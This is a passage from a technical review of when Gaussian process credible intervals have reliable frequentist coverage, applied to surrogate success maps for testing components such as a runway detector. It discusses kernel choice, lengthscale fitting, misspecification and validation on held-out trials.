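Here $b=2$ and coverage is 48 per cent. With 100 runs over the same 4 degrees, the standard error halves but the bias stays the same, and coverage drops to 2 per cent.

Unlike this fixed average, a Gaussian process averages over a narrower range as trials accumulate, which reduces its bias. Its coverage depends on whether the bias shrinks at least as fast as the standard deviation.

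Most of the theory on this question uses the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised form of regression. It writes the true function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with amplitudes $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, and supposes that the data give one noisy measurement of each:

$$X_i=\theta_i+\frac{Z_i}{\sqrt n},$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables and $n$ plays the part of the number of trials. The low frequencies carry the broad shape of the function, and sharp features need high ones. A function has smoothness $\beta$ if $\theta_i^2\le M\,i^{-1-2\beta}$ for some constant $M$. A prior of smoothness $\alpha$ gives each amplitude a Gaussian distribution with variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, and the posterior for $\theta_i$ then has mean $nX_i/(n+i^{1+2\alpha})$ and variance $1/(n+i^{1+2\alpha})$. Beyond about $i=n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$, the posterior mean is close to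 zero whatever the data are.

With $n=1{,}000$ and a prior of smoothness 1, the cut-off is at the tenth wave. The 95 per cent credible ball, which is centred on the posterior mean and holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability, has a radius of about 0.14 in root-mean-square distance. If the true function has smoothness one half, with $\theta_i^2=i^{-2}$, bias alone puts the centre of the ball about 0.28 away from it, so the ball almost never contains it.

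Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, summarise earlier results for priors of fixed smoothness. Credible sets typically have good coverage if the prior is rougher than the truth, which is called undersmoothing, but coverage can be zero if the prior is smoother. Undersmoothing makes the estimate noisier, and it requires an engineer to know how smooth the truth is.

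### Why fitting the smoothness does not solve the problem

Fitting the smoothness or the lengthscale by marginal likelihood gives a good estimate of the true function. In the white noise model, the fitted posterior concentrates around the truth at nearly the best possible rate for a wide range of smoothness. Difficulty arises when the engineer also wants the credible interval to shrink at that rate.

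For functions of smoothness $\beta$, the smallest achievable error is proportional to $n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta)}$. With $n=100{,}000$, and ignoring constants, that is 0.022 for smoothness 1 and 0.010 for smoothness 2. A confidence set $C_n$ is adaptive if its size matches the best rate for the true function's smoothness, without the engineer supplying it. The set is honest over a class of functions $\mathcal F$ if

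$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\Pr\nolimits_f\big(f\in C_n\big)\ge 0.95,$$

which means that the coverage holds for the least favourable function in the class as well as for typical ones.

Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, showed that these two aims conflict. For probability densities with a given number of derivatives, no honest interval can shrink faster on smoother densities than a fixed-length interval designed for the worst case. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (2016) states the consequence for a whole map, which is that no family of pointwise intervals can be honest over even two nested smoothness classes and also as short as possible on each.

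The reason is that an adaptive band implicitly tests whether the function is smooth, since it narrows only when the function appears smooth. If we add a pocket to a smooth function, just too small for $n$ trials to reveal reliably, the data look nearly the same as before, so the band stays narrow and misses the pocket. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) shows that an honest adaptive band for two smoothness classes exists only if the rougher functions stay at least a certain distance from the smoother class. This distance is of the same order as the error in estimating a rough function. For rough functions of smoothness 1, it is about $(\log n/n)^{1/3}$, or 0.19 with 1,000 trials if constants are ignored. To use such a band, the engineer has to rule out shallower pockets in advance.

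Barber's limit came from success-rate functions with no regularity. The limit here remains even when every candidate function is known to be fairly smooth. It is milder, though, because an engineer can still get an honest band that narrows with data by setting its width for the roughest function she is prepared to consider. Low also notes that restrictions on shape can allow shorter intervals. Knowing that success only falls as distance to the runway increases would provide such a restriction, but a glare pocket rules out a similar one for glide slope.

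### Self-similarity and polished tails

Another way out is to assume that the visible part of a function resembles the hidden part. Bull (2012), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, describes a condition of this kind, which Giné and Nickl used to construct adaptive bands: the function must be about equally regular at large and small scales. Szabó and colleagues express self-similarity in terms of energy, the sum of squared amplitudes. Write $E(j,k)=\theta_j^2+\dots+\theta_k^2$ for the energy in waves $j$ to $k$. A function of smoothness $\beta$ is self-similar if, for fixed constants $\varepsilon>0$, $N_0$ and $\rho\ge2$,

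$$E(N,\rho N)\ge\frac{\varepsilon M}{N^{2\beta}}\quad\text{whenever }N\ge N_0.$$

Each block of neighbouring frequencies must hold at least a fixed fraction of the energy typical of that smoothness level. Their weaker condition, the polished tail, does not mention $\beta$:

$$E(N,\infty)\le L_0\,E(N,\rho N)\quad\text{whenever }N\ge N_0.$$

The energy beyond frequency $N$ can be at most $L_0$ times the energy in the block that starts at $N$, so a function cannot have very little energy over a long range of frequencies and then much more at higher ones.

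Szabó and colleagues construct functions that do that. Each has long gaps in which every amplitude is zero. When there are just enough trials for the data to reach the end of a gap but not beyond it, marginal likelihood selects a prior that is too smooth, and the credible ball becomes too small. Along a sequence of increasing sample sizes, its coverage of these functions tends to zero.

For polished-tail functions, multiplying the radius of the fitted credible ball by a large enough constant $L$ makes the coverage tend to 1 for all such functions at once, and the ball still has nearly the best possible size. The result is an asymptotic theorem for the white noise model and does not give a practical value for $L$. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) extends the approach to a more general framework with a "general polished tail" condition.

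*The Annals of Statistics* printed the 2015 paper with comments by several statisticians, all titled *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*. Nickl (2015) objected that nobody knows which $L$ to use in an application. Some inflation is hard to avoid, because even when the right smoothness is known, the usual 95 per cent credible ball does not have exactly 95 per cent coverage in this model. Nickl also showed that the polished-tail condition is stronger than necessary, since honest adaptive balls exist for functions whose energy recurs only over much wider blocks. In their reply, *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015), Szabó and colleagues proved that averaging over the unknown smoothness, instead of using the best-fitting value, gives the same coverage result for polished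 tails. So the fully Bayesian treatment that Quindlen and colleagues judged intractable would not by itself remove the problem.

Szabó and colleagues argue that the excluded functions are rare, because leaving them out makes estimation hardly any easier in the worst case and because a random draw from any of the priors satisfies the condition, for a large enough $N_0$, with probability 1. The second argument depends on believing the prior, and a failure pocket is a reason to doubt it. Suppose a nearly flat map has one pocket covering 1 per cent of the domain. The pocket's energy is spread almost evenly over roughly the first hundred waves, so waves 5 to 10 hold about a sixteenth of the energy from wave 5 onwards, and with $\rho=2$ the condition requires $L_0$ to be at least 16. A pocket a tenth as wide requires at least 160. The inflation factor $L$ depends on $L_0$, so the theorem gives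 no single factor for pockets of every width.

### A covered function with an uncovered peak

These theorems also concern distance averaged over the domain, which a large error in a small region barely changes. If a surrogate gives 0.99 everywhere but the true success rate drops to 0.19 on a thousandth of the domain, the root-mean-square distance between the two functions is only 0.025. Nickl points out that a credible ball can contain the true function while the plotted curves miss it over short stretches. Ghosal (2015) raises the same concern about functions with a bump. He proves that an inflated band, which controls the error at every point, has coverage tending to 1 in the white noise model if the smoothness is known. For fitted smoothness, he gives only a heuristic argument.

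A simulation by Low and Ma (2015) shows that the two kinds of coverage can differ widely. One of their test functions is flat except for a triangular bump that takes up a tenth of the interval and rises 40 per cent above the rest. They generated 1,024 evenly spaced noisy measurements, fitted the prior's smoothness by marginal likelihood, drew 2,000 curves from the posterior and kept the 95 per cent closest to its mean to represent the credible ball. They then formed a band from the highest and lowest of these curves at each point. Over 500 repetitions, the ball contained the true function 98 per cent of the time, but the band contained the whole function only 55 per cent of the time. On four other test functions, the band contained the whole function in at least 97 per cent of repetitions.

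With 8,192 measurements, the band's success rate on the bump fell below 40 per cent. A non-Bayesian adaptive band that Low and Ma had developed with Cai fell from 91 to 30 per cent on the same function, as one would expect if adaptation, rather than the Bayesian method, causes the difficulty. Low and Ma still judged that the Bayesian band performed quite well, because their criterion allows a band to miss a small share of the points. With 1,024 measurements, the missed share was at most 3.3 per cent in 95 per cent of repetitions. That criterion is suitable for judging the overall shape of a curve, but in a success map the missed points may be the ones in the failure pocket.

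For intervals at single points, Szabó and colleagues suggest subtracting one half from the fitted smoothness. This undersmooths the posterior enough to retain coverage under their conditions. They consider it a worst-case correction and expect the ordinary procedure to do well for many functions.

### The Gaussian kernel with a fitted lengthscale

The priors in these theorems have variances that fall as a power of the frequency, as they do for Matérn kernels. With the Gaussian kernel they fall exponentially, and the results are much worse. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, study a close approximation to this kernel in the white noise model, with prior variances

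$$\frac1a\,e^{-i/a}.$$

The inverse-scale parameter $a$ is larger when the lengthscale is shorter, and they fit it by marginal likelihood. They test the method on functions that satisfy an especially strict form of self-similarity, in which every single amplitude has the size typical of its smoothness level:

$$m\le i^{1+2\beta}\theta_i^2\le M\qquad\text{for all }i.$$

These functions have no gaps and no unexpected behaviour in their tails, yet the coverage of the fitted 95 per cent credible ball tends to zero for all of them. Multiplying the radius by any factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$ does not prevent this.

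This factor comes from their bound on the fitted $a$. For smoothness $\beta=1$, the fitted posterior follows the data up to about wave $N=(n/\log n)^{1/3}$ at most and is nearly zero beyond it. If it reaches that wave, the total posterior variance is about $N/n$ and the squared bias about $N^{-2}$. The ratio of squared bias to variance is therefore $n/N^3=\log n$, so the bias is $\sqrt{\log n}$ times the posterior standard deviation, apart from constants. This factor is 2.6 for $n=1{,}000$ and 3.7 for a million. Because it grows with $n$, though slowly, more data make the coverage worse.

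The method works on functions as smooth as the kernel assumes. For analytic functions, whose amplitudes fall exponentially fast, Hadji and Szabó prove that a ball inflated by a large enough constant has coverage tending to 1. They also prove that two repairs work for rougher functions:

- Multiplying the radius by $L\log n$, for a large enough constant $L$, gives coverage tending to 1 for polished-tail functions, whether one fits $a$ or averages over it.
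- Multiplying the fitted $a$ by $\log n$ gives coverage tending to 1 for the strictly self-similar functions, again after inflation by a large enough constant.

The second repair is to undersmooth deliberately. In the example with $\beta=1$, this moves the cut-off from $N$ to $N\log n$, which reduces the squared bias to about $1/(\log n)^2$ of the posterior variance.

### Coverage at the peak

Hadji and Szabó then simulated ordinary regression with a standard software package and the Gaussian kernel itself. The true function on the interval from 0 to 1 had amplitudes $i^{-3/2}\cos i$. They drew $n$ conditions at random, added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 to the function's values, and fitted both the inverse scale and the noise variance by marginal likelihood. They repeated this 100 times for each $n$ and counted how often the 95 per cent pointwise intervals contained the truth at three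 conditions, one of them the function's peak at 0.3188. Here the repairs used the factor $\log n$ with no further constant. Each cell of the table gives the results for $n=100$, 500 and 1,000 in that order.

| Regression | Standard intervals | Intervals widened by $\log n$ | Fitted $a$ multiplied by $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 0.25 | 84, 69, 57% | 100, 100, 100% | 98, 98, 97% |
| Coverage at the peak | 1, 1, 0% | 96, 98, 100% | 35, 55, 50% |
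| Coverage at 0.75 | 98, 92, 97% | 100, 100, 100% | 99, 96, 98% |
| Average width | 0.40, 0.24, 0.18 | 1.82, 1.47, 1.25 | 0.75, 0.53, 0.43 |

For pass/fail data, they kept the same function as the latent function and applied the logistic link to it. The cells here give the results for $n=100$, 200 and 500.

| Pass/fail classification | Standard intervals | Intervals widened by $\log n$ | Fitted $a$ multiplied by $\log n$ |
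|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 0.25 | 90, 90, 89% | 100, 100, 100% | 91, 94, 95% |
| Coverage at the peak | 29, 16, 12% | 98, 98, 100% | 42, 36, 45% |
| Coverage at 0.75 | 92, 88, 85% | 100, 100, 100% | 94, 94, 95% |
| Average width (latent scale) | 3.27, 0.82, 0.35 | 15.05, 4.35, 2.17 | 3.68, 1.27, 0.76 |

If an interval's true coverage is 95 per cent, its observed coverage over 100 repetitions will typically fall between about 91 and 99 per cent, so chance cannot explain the figures at the peak. An engineer who checked the surrogate only at 0.75 would find almost nothing wrong.

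Multiplying the fitted $a$ by $\log n$ restores good coverage at 0.25 and 0.75, with intervals about twice as wide in regression, but coverage at the peak reaches at most 55 per cent. The theorem concerns balls rather than single points, so this does not contradict it. Only the widened intervals cover the peak reliably, and in regression they are 4.6 to 6.9 times as wide as the standard ones. With the average widths for 500 pass/fail trials and each interval centred on a success rate of one half, the standard interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54, the one with the adjusted $a$ from 0.41 to 0.59, and the widened one from 0.25 to 0.75.

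The test function is a severe one because its waves line up near 0.318 and form a cusp, which falls away on both sides like the square root of the distance. Smoothing would distort a rounded peak less. But a success map can have features just as sharp, and finding them is often the reason for drawing the map. Swapping passes and failures turns this peak into a trough in $p(x)$ and leaves the intervals' coverage unchanged. A surrogate that smooths over the trough overstates the success rate where the component is weakest, and its narrow interval makes the error look well supported.

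### Matérn kernels and ordinary regression

Rougher kernels have better theory behind them. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, work with ordinary regression at randomly chosen conditions instead of the white noise model. Their prior has a kernel of Matérn type with fixed smoothness $\alpha=\nu+\tfrac12$, where $\nu$ is the usual Matérn parameter. They derive an approximate formula for the coverage at each condition, in which $b_n(x)$ is the bias at $x$ divided by the standard deviation of the posterior mean over repeated trials:

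$$\Phi\big(u_n+b_n(x)\big)-\Phi\big(-u_n+b_n(x)\big).$$

This is the formula from the autopilot example, except that $u_n$ is larger than 1.96 because the posterior variance allows for bias as well as noise. When the truth is smoother than the prior, the actual bias becomes negligible, but the allowance remains as a safety margin. For $\nu=3/2$, the posterior variance is 4/3 of the variance due to noise, so $u_n=2.26$ and a nominal 95 per cent interval has limiting coverage of 97.6 per cent. For $\nu=5/2$, the limiting coverage is 96.9 per cent. Bands for the whole function are conservative in the same way.

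When the prior is exactly as smooth as the truth, the coverage can approach any value between 0 and 1, depending on the function. When the prior is smoother than the truth, coverage tends to zero at every condition for some functions. In simulations with a rough test function, a nominal 90 per cent band with $\nu=0.1$ contained the whole function in at least 99 per cent of 1,000 data sets. With $\nu=1.2$ it contained the function in none of them, whether they had 200, 500 or 2,000 measurements. Yang and colleagues' test function has smoothness just below 0.7, so even $\nu=1/2$, the roughest of the common choices, would count as too smooth.

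Yang and colleagues fix the smoothness in advance, but engineers usually fit part of the kernel. In *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015) fit the prior's scale from regression data at fixed conditions. They prove that, for functions that satisfy a polished-tail condition, inflated intervals cover the truth at any chosen fraction of the tested conditions, such as 95 per cent, with probability tending to 1. Like average coverage, this guarantee allows the intervals to miss the truth throughout a small pocket of conditions.

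Both regression theorems assume Gaussian noise of known variance, and both are in practice asymptotic. Yang and colleagues bound the error of their formula for a finite number of trials, but they do not specify the constants in the bound. None of these coverage theorems applies to pass/fail data. The evidence here for such data is a simulation by Hadji and Szabó. In their plotted examples, a Matérn kernel with fitted parameters captured the regression function better than the Gaussian kernel did, but the computation was too slow for them to measure its coverage over repeated trials.

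Slow computation is also why engineers with many trials replace the exact posterior with a sparse or variational approximation, as the scalable version of smoothed model checking does. A coverage theorem for the exact posterior does not automatically apply to an approximation. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves a coverage theorem for an approximation that represents the Gaussian process by a limited number of features. The approximation's intervals have at least their stated coverage in the limit if the number of features grows slightly faster than accurate estimation requires and the noise level is known or consistently estimated.

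Quadrature estimates integrals, which are easier to estimate than values at single conditions. Szabó and colleagues note that for sufficiently smooth summaries of a function, the bias can become negligible, and credible intervals then have the right coverage. In a success map, the corresponding summary is the average success rate over the operating domain, which can be high even when the component fails in a small part of that domain.

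## When the kernel does not fit the component

Most of the coverage theorems vary only one assumption, the smoothness of the prior. An engineer can also get the lengthscale, the output scale $s$, the noise or the link function wrong, and a kernel that suits one part of the operating domain may not suit another. Statisticians use "misspecification" for any such mismatch between the model and the process that generated the data. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, consider some misspecification unavoidable in practice and require only that a model's predictions be good enough for the intended use. In a success map, misspecification is dangerous when it produces narrow intervals where the component fails.

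### A kernel that is too smooth

Suppose the runway detector gives each image a confidence score, and the margin is this score minus the detection threshold. The simulator is deterministic, so the engineer sets the noise to zero. She has results at 2, 3 and 4 nautical miles and wants to know the margin at 1 nautical mile. The table gives the posterior standard deviation there, for a prior variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 2 nautical miles.

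| Trials at | Gaussian kernel | Matérn kernel, $\nu=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

With this Matérn kernel, the farther trials do not change the result at 2 nautical miles. With the Gaussian kernel, they cut the standard deviation there by more than half, even though they give no direct evidence about close range, where the runway may fill the frame and the detector may miss it.

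Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, trace this behaviour to the kernel's analyticity. Near any point, an analytic function equals its Taylor series, which depends only on the function's value and derivatives at that point. Two analytic functions that agree on any open region, however small, therefore agree everywhere. An engineer who chooses the Gaussian kernel thus assumes that knowing the map perfectly in one small region would determine the rest of it. A map that is exactly flat at long range and dips at short range breaks this assumption, because an analytic function that is flat on one stretch is flat everywhere.

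Karvonen and Oates illustrate the effect with two circumstances that each range from −2 to 2, and a lengthscale of 2. All the trials lie on a grid in the corner where both circumstances exceed 1, which is a sixteenth of the domain. With Matérn kernels of $\nu=1/2$ and $3/2$, the posterior variance rises rapidly outside that corner. With the Gaussian kernel, the variance stays far smaller over the whole domain and is practically zero where both circumstances lie between 0 and 1. Adding trials in the corner lowers this variance everywhere.

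They also prove a bound. If one circumstance varies over an interval of width $w$, and the engineer runs $n$ noise-free trials anywhere in it, then with prior variance 1

$$\sigma^2(x)\le 2\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,w}{\ell}\right)^{2n}\frac{1}{n!}\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ in the interval.}$$

The bound does not depend on where the trials are. The detector's distances span 3.9 nautical miles, so with a lengthscale of 3.9 nautical miles the bound for ten trials is $2\cdot2^{10}/10!\approx0.0006$. The standard deviation is then at most 0.024 at every distance, even at 0.1 nautical miles when all ten trials lie beyond 3 nautical miles.

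A similar bound holds for grids in several dimensions. With noisy results, the variance still tends to zero on every bounded region once the trials densely fill some open patch, but the theorem gives no rate. With two or more circumstances, the variance does not always tend to zero. For example, if every trial has the same distance and only the glide slope varies, the variance at other distances stays above a positive limit.

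### The no-empty-ball property

A kernel has the no-empty-ball property if the posterior variance tends to zero across the domain exactly when the trials become dense in it. With such a kernel, a ball that contains no trials keeps some uncertainty, however many trials the engineer runs elsewhere. The Gaussian kernel lacks this property. For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates prove that

$$\sigma^2(x)\ge C\,\delta^{2\nu},$$

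where $\delta$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest trial, provided it is at most 1. The constant $C$ depends on neither the noise nor the number and position of the trials. With $\nu=3/2$, halving the distance to the nearest trial lowers this floor by a factor of eight, and no number of more distant trials can lower it at all.

Refitting the lengthscale doesn't give the Gaussian kernel such a floor. A shorter lengthscale delays the fall in variance, but it does so across the whole domain. With a lengthscale of 1 nautical mile and 100 noise-free trials, all beyond 3 nautical miles, the bound still puts the standard deviation below 0.00003 at every distance. Karvonen and Oates show that if the lengthscale shrinks just fast enough for the variance among the trials to fall at the moderate rate typical of a Matérn kernel, the variance where there are no trials falls at the same rate. Refitting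 the output scale doesn't help either. Karvonen and Oates report that fitting the parameters to data is often enough to correct overconfidence with Matérn kernels.

In practice a computer cannot reach such small variances, because the matrix calculations fail first. The condition number of the kernel matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how much rounding errors can grow. Karvonen and Oates show that after one more trial at $x$, the condition number is at least the prior variance divided by $\sigma^2(x)$, so a tiny variance implies an enormous condition number. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers up to about $10^{16}$. On an interval half a lengthscale wide, the Gaussian kernel matrix exceeded that limit with eight evenly spaced points, and the theoretical lower bound for 21 points is about $10^{24}$.

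Software avoids the breakdown by adding a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal of the matrix. The GPy library adds $10^{-8}$ and GPyTorch adds $10^{-6}$. Adding it is equivalent to assuming the results are noisy, so the software fits a different model from the one the engineer chose.

Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ or $5/2$ as the default when there is no real prior information. When an engineer has good reason to think the function is infinitely differentiable, they suggest kernels less extreme than the Gaussian. GPy and the widely used library scikit-learn default to the Gaussian kernel.

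They concede that the Gaussian kernel often works, as three decades of use in machine learning have shown, and that it is far less dangerous with noisy data than with exact data. For success maps, their warning therefore applies most to surrogates fitted to exact margins from a deterministic simulator, when the trials leave part of the domain empty. But noisy results and trials across the whole domain do not make the kernel safe, since it had poor coverage at the peak in Hadji and Szabó's simulations.

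### Lengthscales when nearly every trial passes

A kernel of the right smoothness can still have the wrong scale. For example, the autopilot's mean altitude margin is 12 feet at most roll angles but drops to 4 feet in a trough around 20 degrees. If every trial falls outside the trough, the measured margins all lie close to 12 feet. An engineer who fits a constant mean and an output scale to them might get a mean of 12 feet and an $s$ of 1 foot. The 95 per cent interval in the untested trough then runs from about 10 to 14 feet at its widest, whatever the lengthscale.

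For pass/fail trials, marginal likelihood can strongly favour long lengthscales. Suppose the detector passes 20 trials at 20 conditions, and the engineer uses the probit link with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. The prior for the success rate at each condition is then uniform between 0 and 1. If the lengthscale is very short, the 20 success rates are independent and each trial passes with probability one half, so the marginal likelihood is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. If the lengthscale is very long, all 20 conditions share one success rate $u$, and the marginal likelihood is

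$$\int_0^1 u^{20}\,du=\frac1{21}.$$

The long lengthscale makes the data about 50,000 times as probable, so the optimiser selects it. The trials don't show that the success rate stays constant between the tested conditions.

If one particular trial fails and the other 19 pass, the marginal likelihood is still higher with the long lengthscale. It is $1/420$, compared with $2^{-20}$ for the short one, a ratio of about 2,500. A model that gave the failing condition its own success rate and let the other 19 share one would have a higher marginal likelihood than either, $\frac12\cdot\frac1{20}=\frac1{40}$. But a single lengthscale can't produce that model on an evenly spaced grid, since any lengthscale short enough to separate the failing condition from its neighbours also separates the neighbours from one another.

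Fitting the prior mean as well removes the preference for long lengthscales. A high enough mean makes 20 passes nearly certain at any lengthscale, so the marginal likelihood is almost flat with respect to lengthscale and the fitted value is close to arbitrary.

### Allowing for a range of lengthscales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, address this problem directly. ("Hyperparameters" is the usual name for the lengthscales, output scale and noise level.) They note that with few data, short and long lengthscales often explain the results about equally well, so the true lengthscale may be much shorter than the fitted one. Their method has three steps:

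1. The engineer chooses a prior for the lengthscales and calculates their posterior from the trials.
2. She finds a lower limit $\ell'$ and an upper limit $\ell''$ that enclose, say, 95 per cent of that posterior.
3. She keeps the usual posterior mean but takes the standard deviation from the surrogate with the shortest lengthscales, $\ell'$, and multiplies it by a safety factor.

The factor is needed because the shortest lengthscale does not always give the largest standard deviation. Capone and colleagues prove that the standard deviation for any lengthscales in the range is at most $\gamma$ times the one for $\ell'$, where $\gamma^2$ is the product of the ratios $\ell''/\ell'$ over all circumstances. For example, if the lengthscales range from 1 to 3 nautical miles for distance and from 1 to 3 degrees for glide slope, $\gamma=3$.

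The full theorem also accounts for how the posterior mean changes with the lengthscale. It adds $2\lVert y\rVert/\sigma_n$ to the number of standard deviations before multiplying by $\gamma$, where $\lVert y\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared results. For 100 margins of about 10 feet each and noise of 4 feet, the added term is 50, so with $\gamma=3$ the band extends more than 150 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical factor is very large, and in their experiments they used $\sqrt2$ standard deviations for every method. The results therefore test the choice of lengthscale but not the theorem.

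The table gives the share of held-out measurements that fell outside the intervals. The robot-arm data are from Sarcos, a standard benchmark with 21 inputs.

| Data set and number of training points | Best-fitting parameters | Average over parameters | Capone and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| House prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
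| Robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

A correct Gaussian posterior would leave about 16 per cent of function values outside intervals of this width. Measurement noise can add misses, but it is the same for all three methods. The new method had the fewest misses, or tied for the fewest, on every data set. But on the house-price data, all three methods missed more often with 450 training points than with 50, so uncertainty about the parameters can't have been the only problem.

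The guarantee also assumes that the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process with the chosen type of kernel and lengthscales from the chosen prior. If every trial passes, the posterior can concentrate on lengthscales so long that even the lower limit is wider than a failure pocket. A lower limit set from the engineer's knowledge of the component, such as the width of the range of angles at which glare reaches the camera, would not have this weakness.

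### One lengthscale for flat and steep regions

Karvonen and Oates leave open whether it is reasonable to use a stationary kernel, which depends only on the separation between two conditions, and add in a footnote that it "probably is not". Suppose the detector succeeds 99 per cent of the time beyond 1 nautical mile and 20 per cent of the time within 0.8. A long lengthscale fits the flat stretch but smooths out the drop, so the surrogate overstates the success rate just inside 1 nautical mile. A short lengthscale can follow the drop but produces spurious ripples and needlessly wide intervals over the 3 nautical miles where the success rate is constant.

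Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2023), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, show this compromise on a test function with two flat regions and a steep drop between them. To avoid it, they use a deep Gaussian process, which warps the operating conditions with one or more Gaussian processes and then applies an ordinary Gaussian process to the warped conditions. In the detector example, the warp could stretch the interval from 0.8 to 1 nautical mile and compress everything beyond it, so that a single lengthscale would suit both. Booth and colleagues draw thousands of possible warps from their posterior and average the predictions, so the engineer does not specify the warp.

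The trial results influence the warp, so they affect the intervals as well as the estimate. A steep drop can therefore widen the intervals near it. On the test function, the standard deviation was large both around the drop and far from the trials.

Booth and colleagues also simulated airflow around a wing section, varying seven conditions and shape parameters, and counted a lift-to-drag ratio below 3 as a failure. With 500 runs spread evenly over the domain, the deep model predicted the ratio and distinguished failures from passes more accurately than a stationary model. They warn that the deep model can overfit if the true function is equally smooth everywhere. A second layer of warping did not improve the median result and made the worst results worse. A faster approximate version performed poorly on these small data sets.

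Better estimates do not guarantee correct intervals. In *Bayesian Treed Vecchia Gaussian Process Emulation via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Ye and Ma (2026) divide the domain into boxes, each with its own Gaussian process. The Vecchia approximation makes large data sets manageable by conditioning each result on a few nearby ones. On an artificial function of ten inputs, their method's median root-mean-square error was 0.41, about half that of a stationary model, a deep model and an older method that also uses boxes. But its 95 per cent intervals covered the truth only 88 per cent of the time, and the deep model's intervals covered it 77 per cent of the time. The older method reached 95 per cent coverage with intervals more than twice as wide.

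Their main application, a simulator of the sea level that hurricanes cause at one point on the Florida coast, resembles a success map. About 62 per cent of the storms cause no rise there, and the rise grows steeply with storm strength for some landfall locations. The table gives the results for 10,000 training runs.

| Surrogate | Root-mean-square error (metres) | Coverage of 95% intervals | Time per fit |
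|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.296 | 78% | 25 minutes |
| Separate boxes | 0.312 | 86% | 32 minutes |
| Deep | 0.335 | 90% | 13 hours |

Here the flexible models had better coverage but slightly larger errors. Ye and Ma fitted the deep model only once because it took so long. None of the three models reached 95 per cent coverage, and these figures are averages over all storms. If the intervals from the model with boxes covered every storm that caused no rise, they covered only 64 per cent of the others.

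The flat part also caused a problem when every run in a box gave zero. The prior that Ye and Ma had used for their artificial examples could then make a quantity in the fitting algorithm infinite, so they switched to another prior. A success map with large regions where every run passes could cause the same problem.

Other comparisons also suggest that flexibility helps but has drawbacks. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) reports a moderate but consistent improvement from a non-stationary kernel, though fitting became so slow that the experiments ended early. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that deep Gaussian processes learn unreliably from small data sets.

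A flexible model also needs some results from the steep region to adapt to it. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, trained surrogates on conditions drawn at random from those expected in use, where failures were very rare. The first surrogates were so poor that later trials chosen with their help could not correct them. If a deep model is trained only on passes, nothing in its data will lead it to stretch the region around a pocket of failures.

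### The wrong noise or link

Suppose the detector passes 90 per cent of runs at every condition, with results varying because the clouds differ from run to run, and the engineer makes one run at each of 20 conditions. If she treats each result as an exact value of $p(x)$ by setting the noise to zero, the regression formulas give a posterior mean of 1 or 0 and a posterior variance of zero at every tested condition. Each interval is then a single point that excludes the true value of 0.9. Between the tested conditions, the surrogate's estimate rises and falls to fit random variation in the results.

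The reverse mistake is to assume noise where there is none. If a deterministic simulator fails at 3.5 degrees and passes at 3.4 and 3.6, the component will fail at 3.5 every time, but a surrogate with a large noise variance smooths the failure away as noise. An engineer can check for noise by repeating a few trials and seeing whether the results change.

The assumed noise can also have the wrong form. Quindlen and colleagues assume that turbulence scatters the margin equally at every condition, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. If the mean margin is 2 and the engineer assumes $\varepsilon=1$, she gets a success rate of $\Phi(2)=0.98$. But if turbulence doubles $\varepsilon$ near the ground, the true rate there is $\Phi(1)=0.84$. More runs at other altitudes would narrow the interval around 0.98 without correcting the estimate.

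### Testing a kernel on held-out trials

An engineer can check the model by holding back some trials, predicting them, and counting how many fall inside their predicted intervals. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) compares surrogates this way, splitting 500 runs into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. An engineer can also divide each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation, with noise included in that deviation. If the model is right, these standardized residuals follow a standard Gaussian.

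Checking trials one at a time ignores the correlations between them, which the kernel describes. Suppose two neighbouring held-out trials have standardized residuals of 1.5 and −1.5. Each lies inside its 95 per cent interval. But if the surrogate predicts a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, they should usually be close together, and a pair this far apart would occur less than once in a billion times. A true function that is rougher than the kernel allows can produce such pairs.

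Graziani and Ngom use the Mahalanobis distance to test all the residuals together. If $r$ is the column of prediction errors for $m$ held-out trials and $V$ is the covariance matrix that the surrogate predicts for them, then

$$\chi^2=r^{\top}V^{-1}r$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom when the model is right. In the example, $\chi^2$ is 45 with 2 degrees of freedom. If both residuals were 1.5, it would be an unremarkable 2.4.

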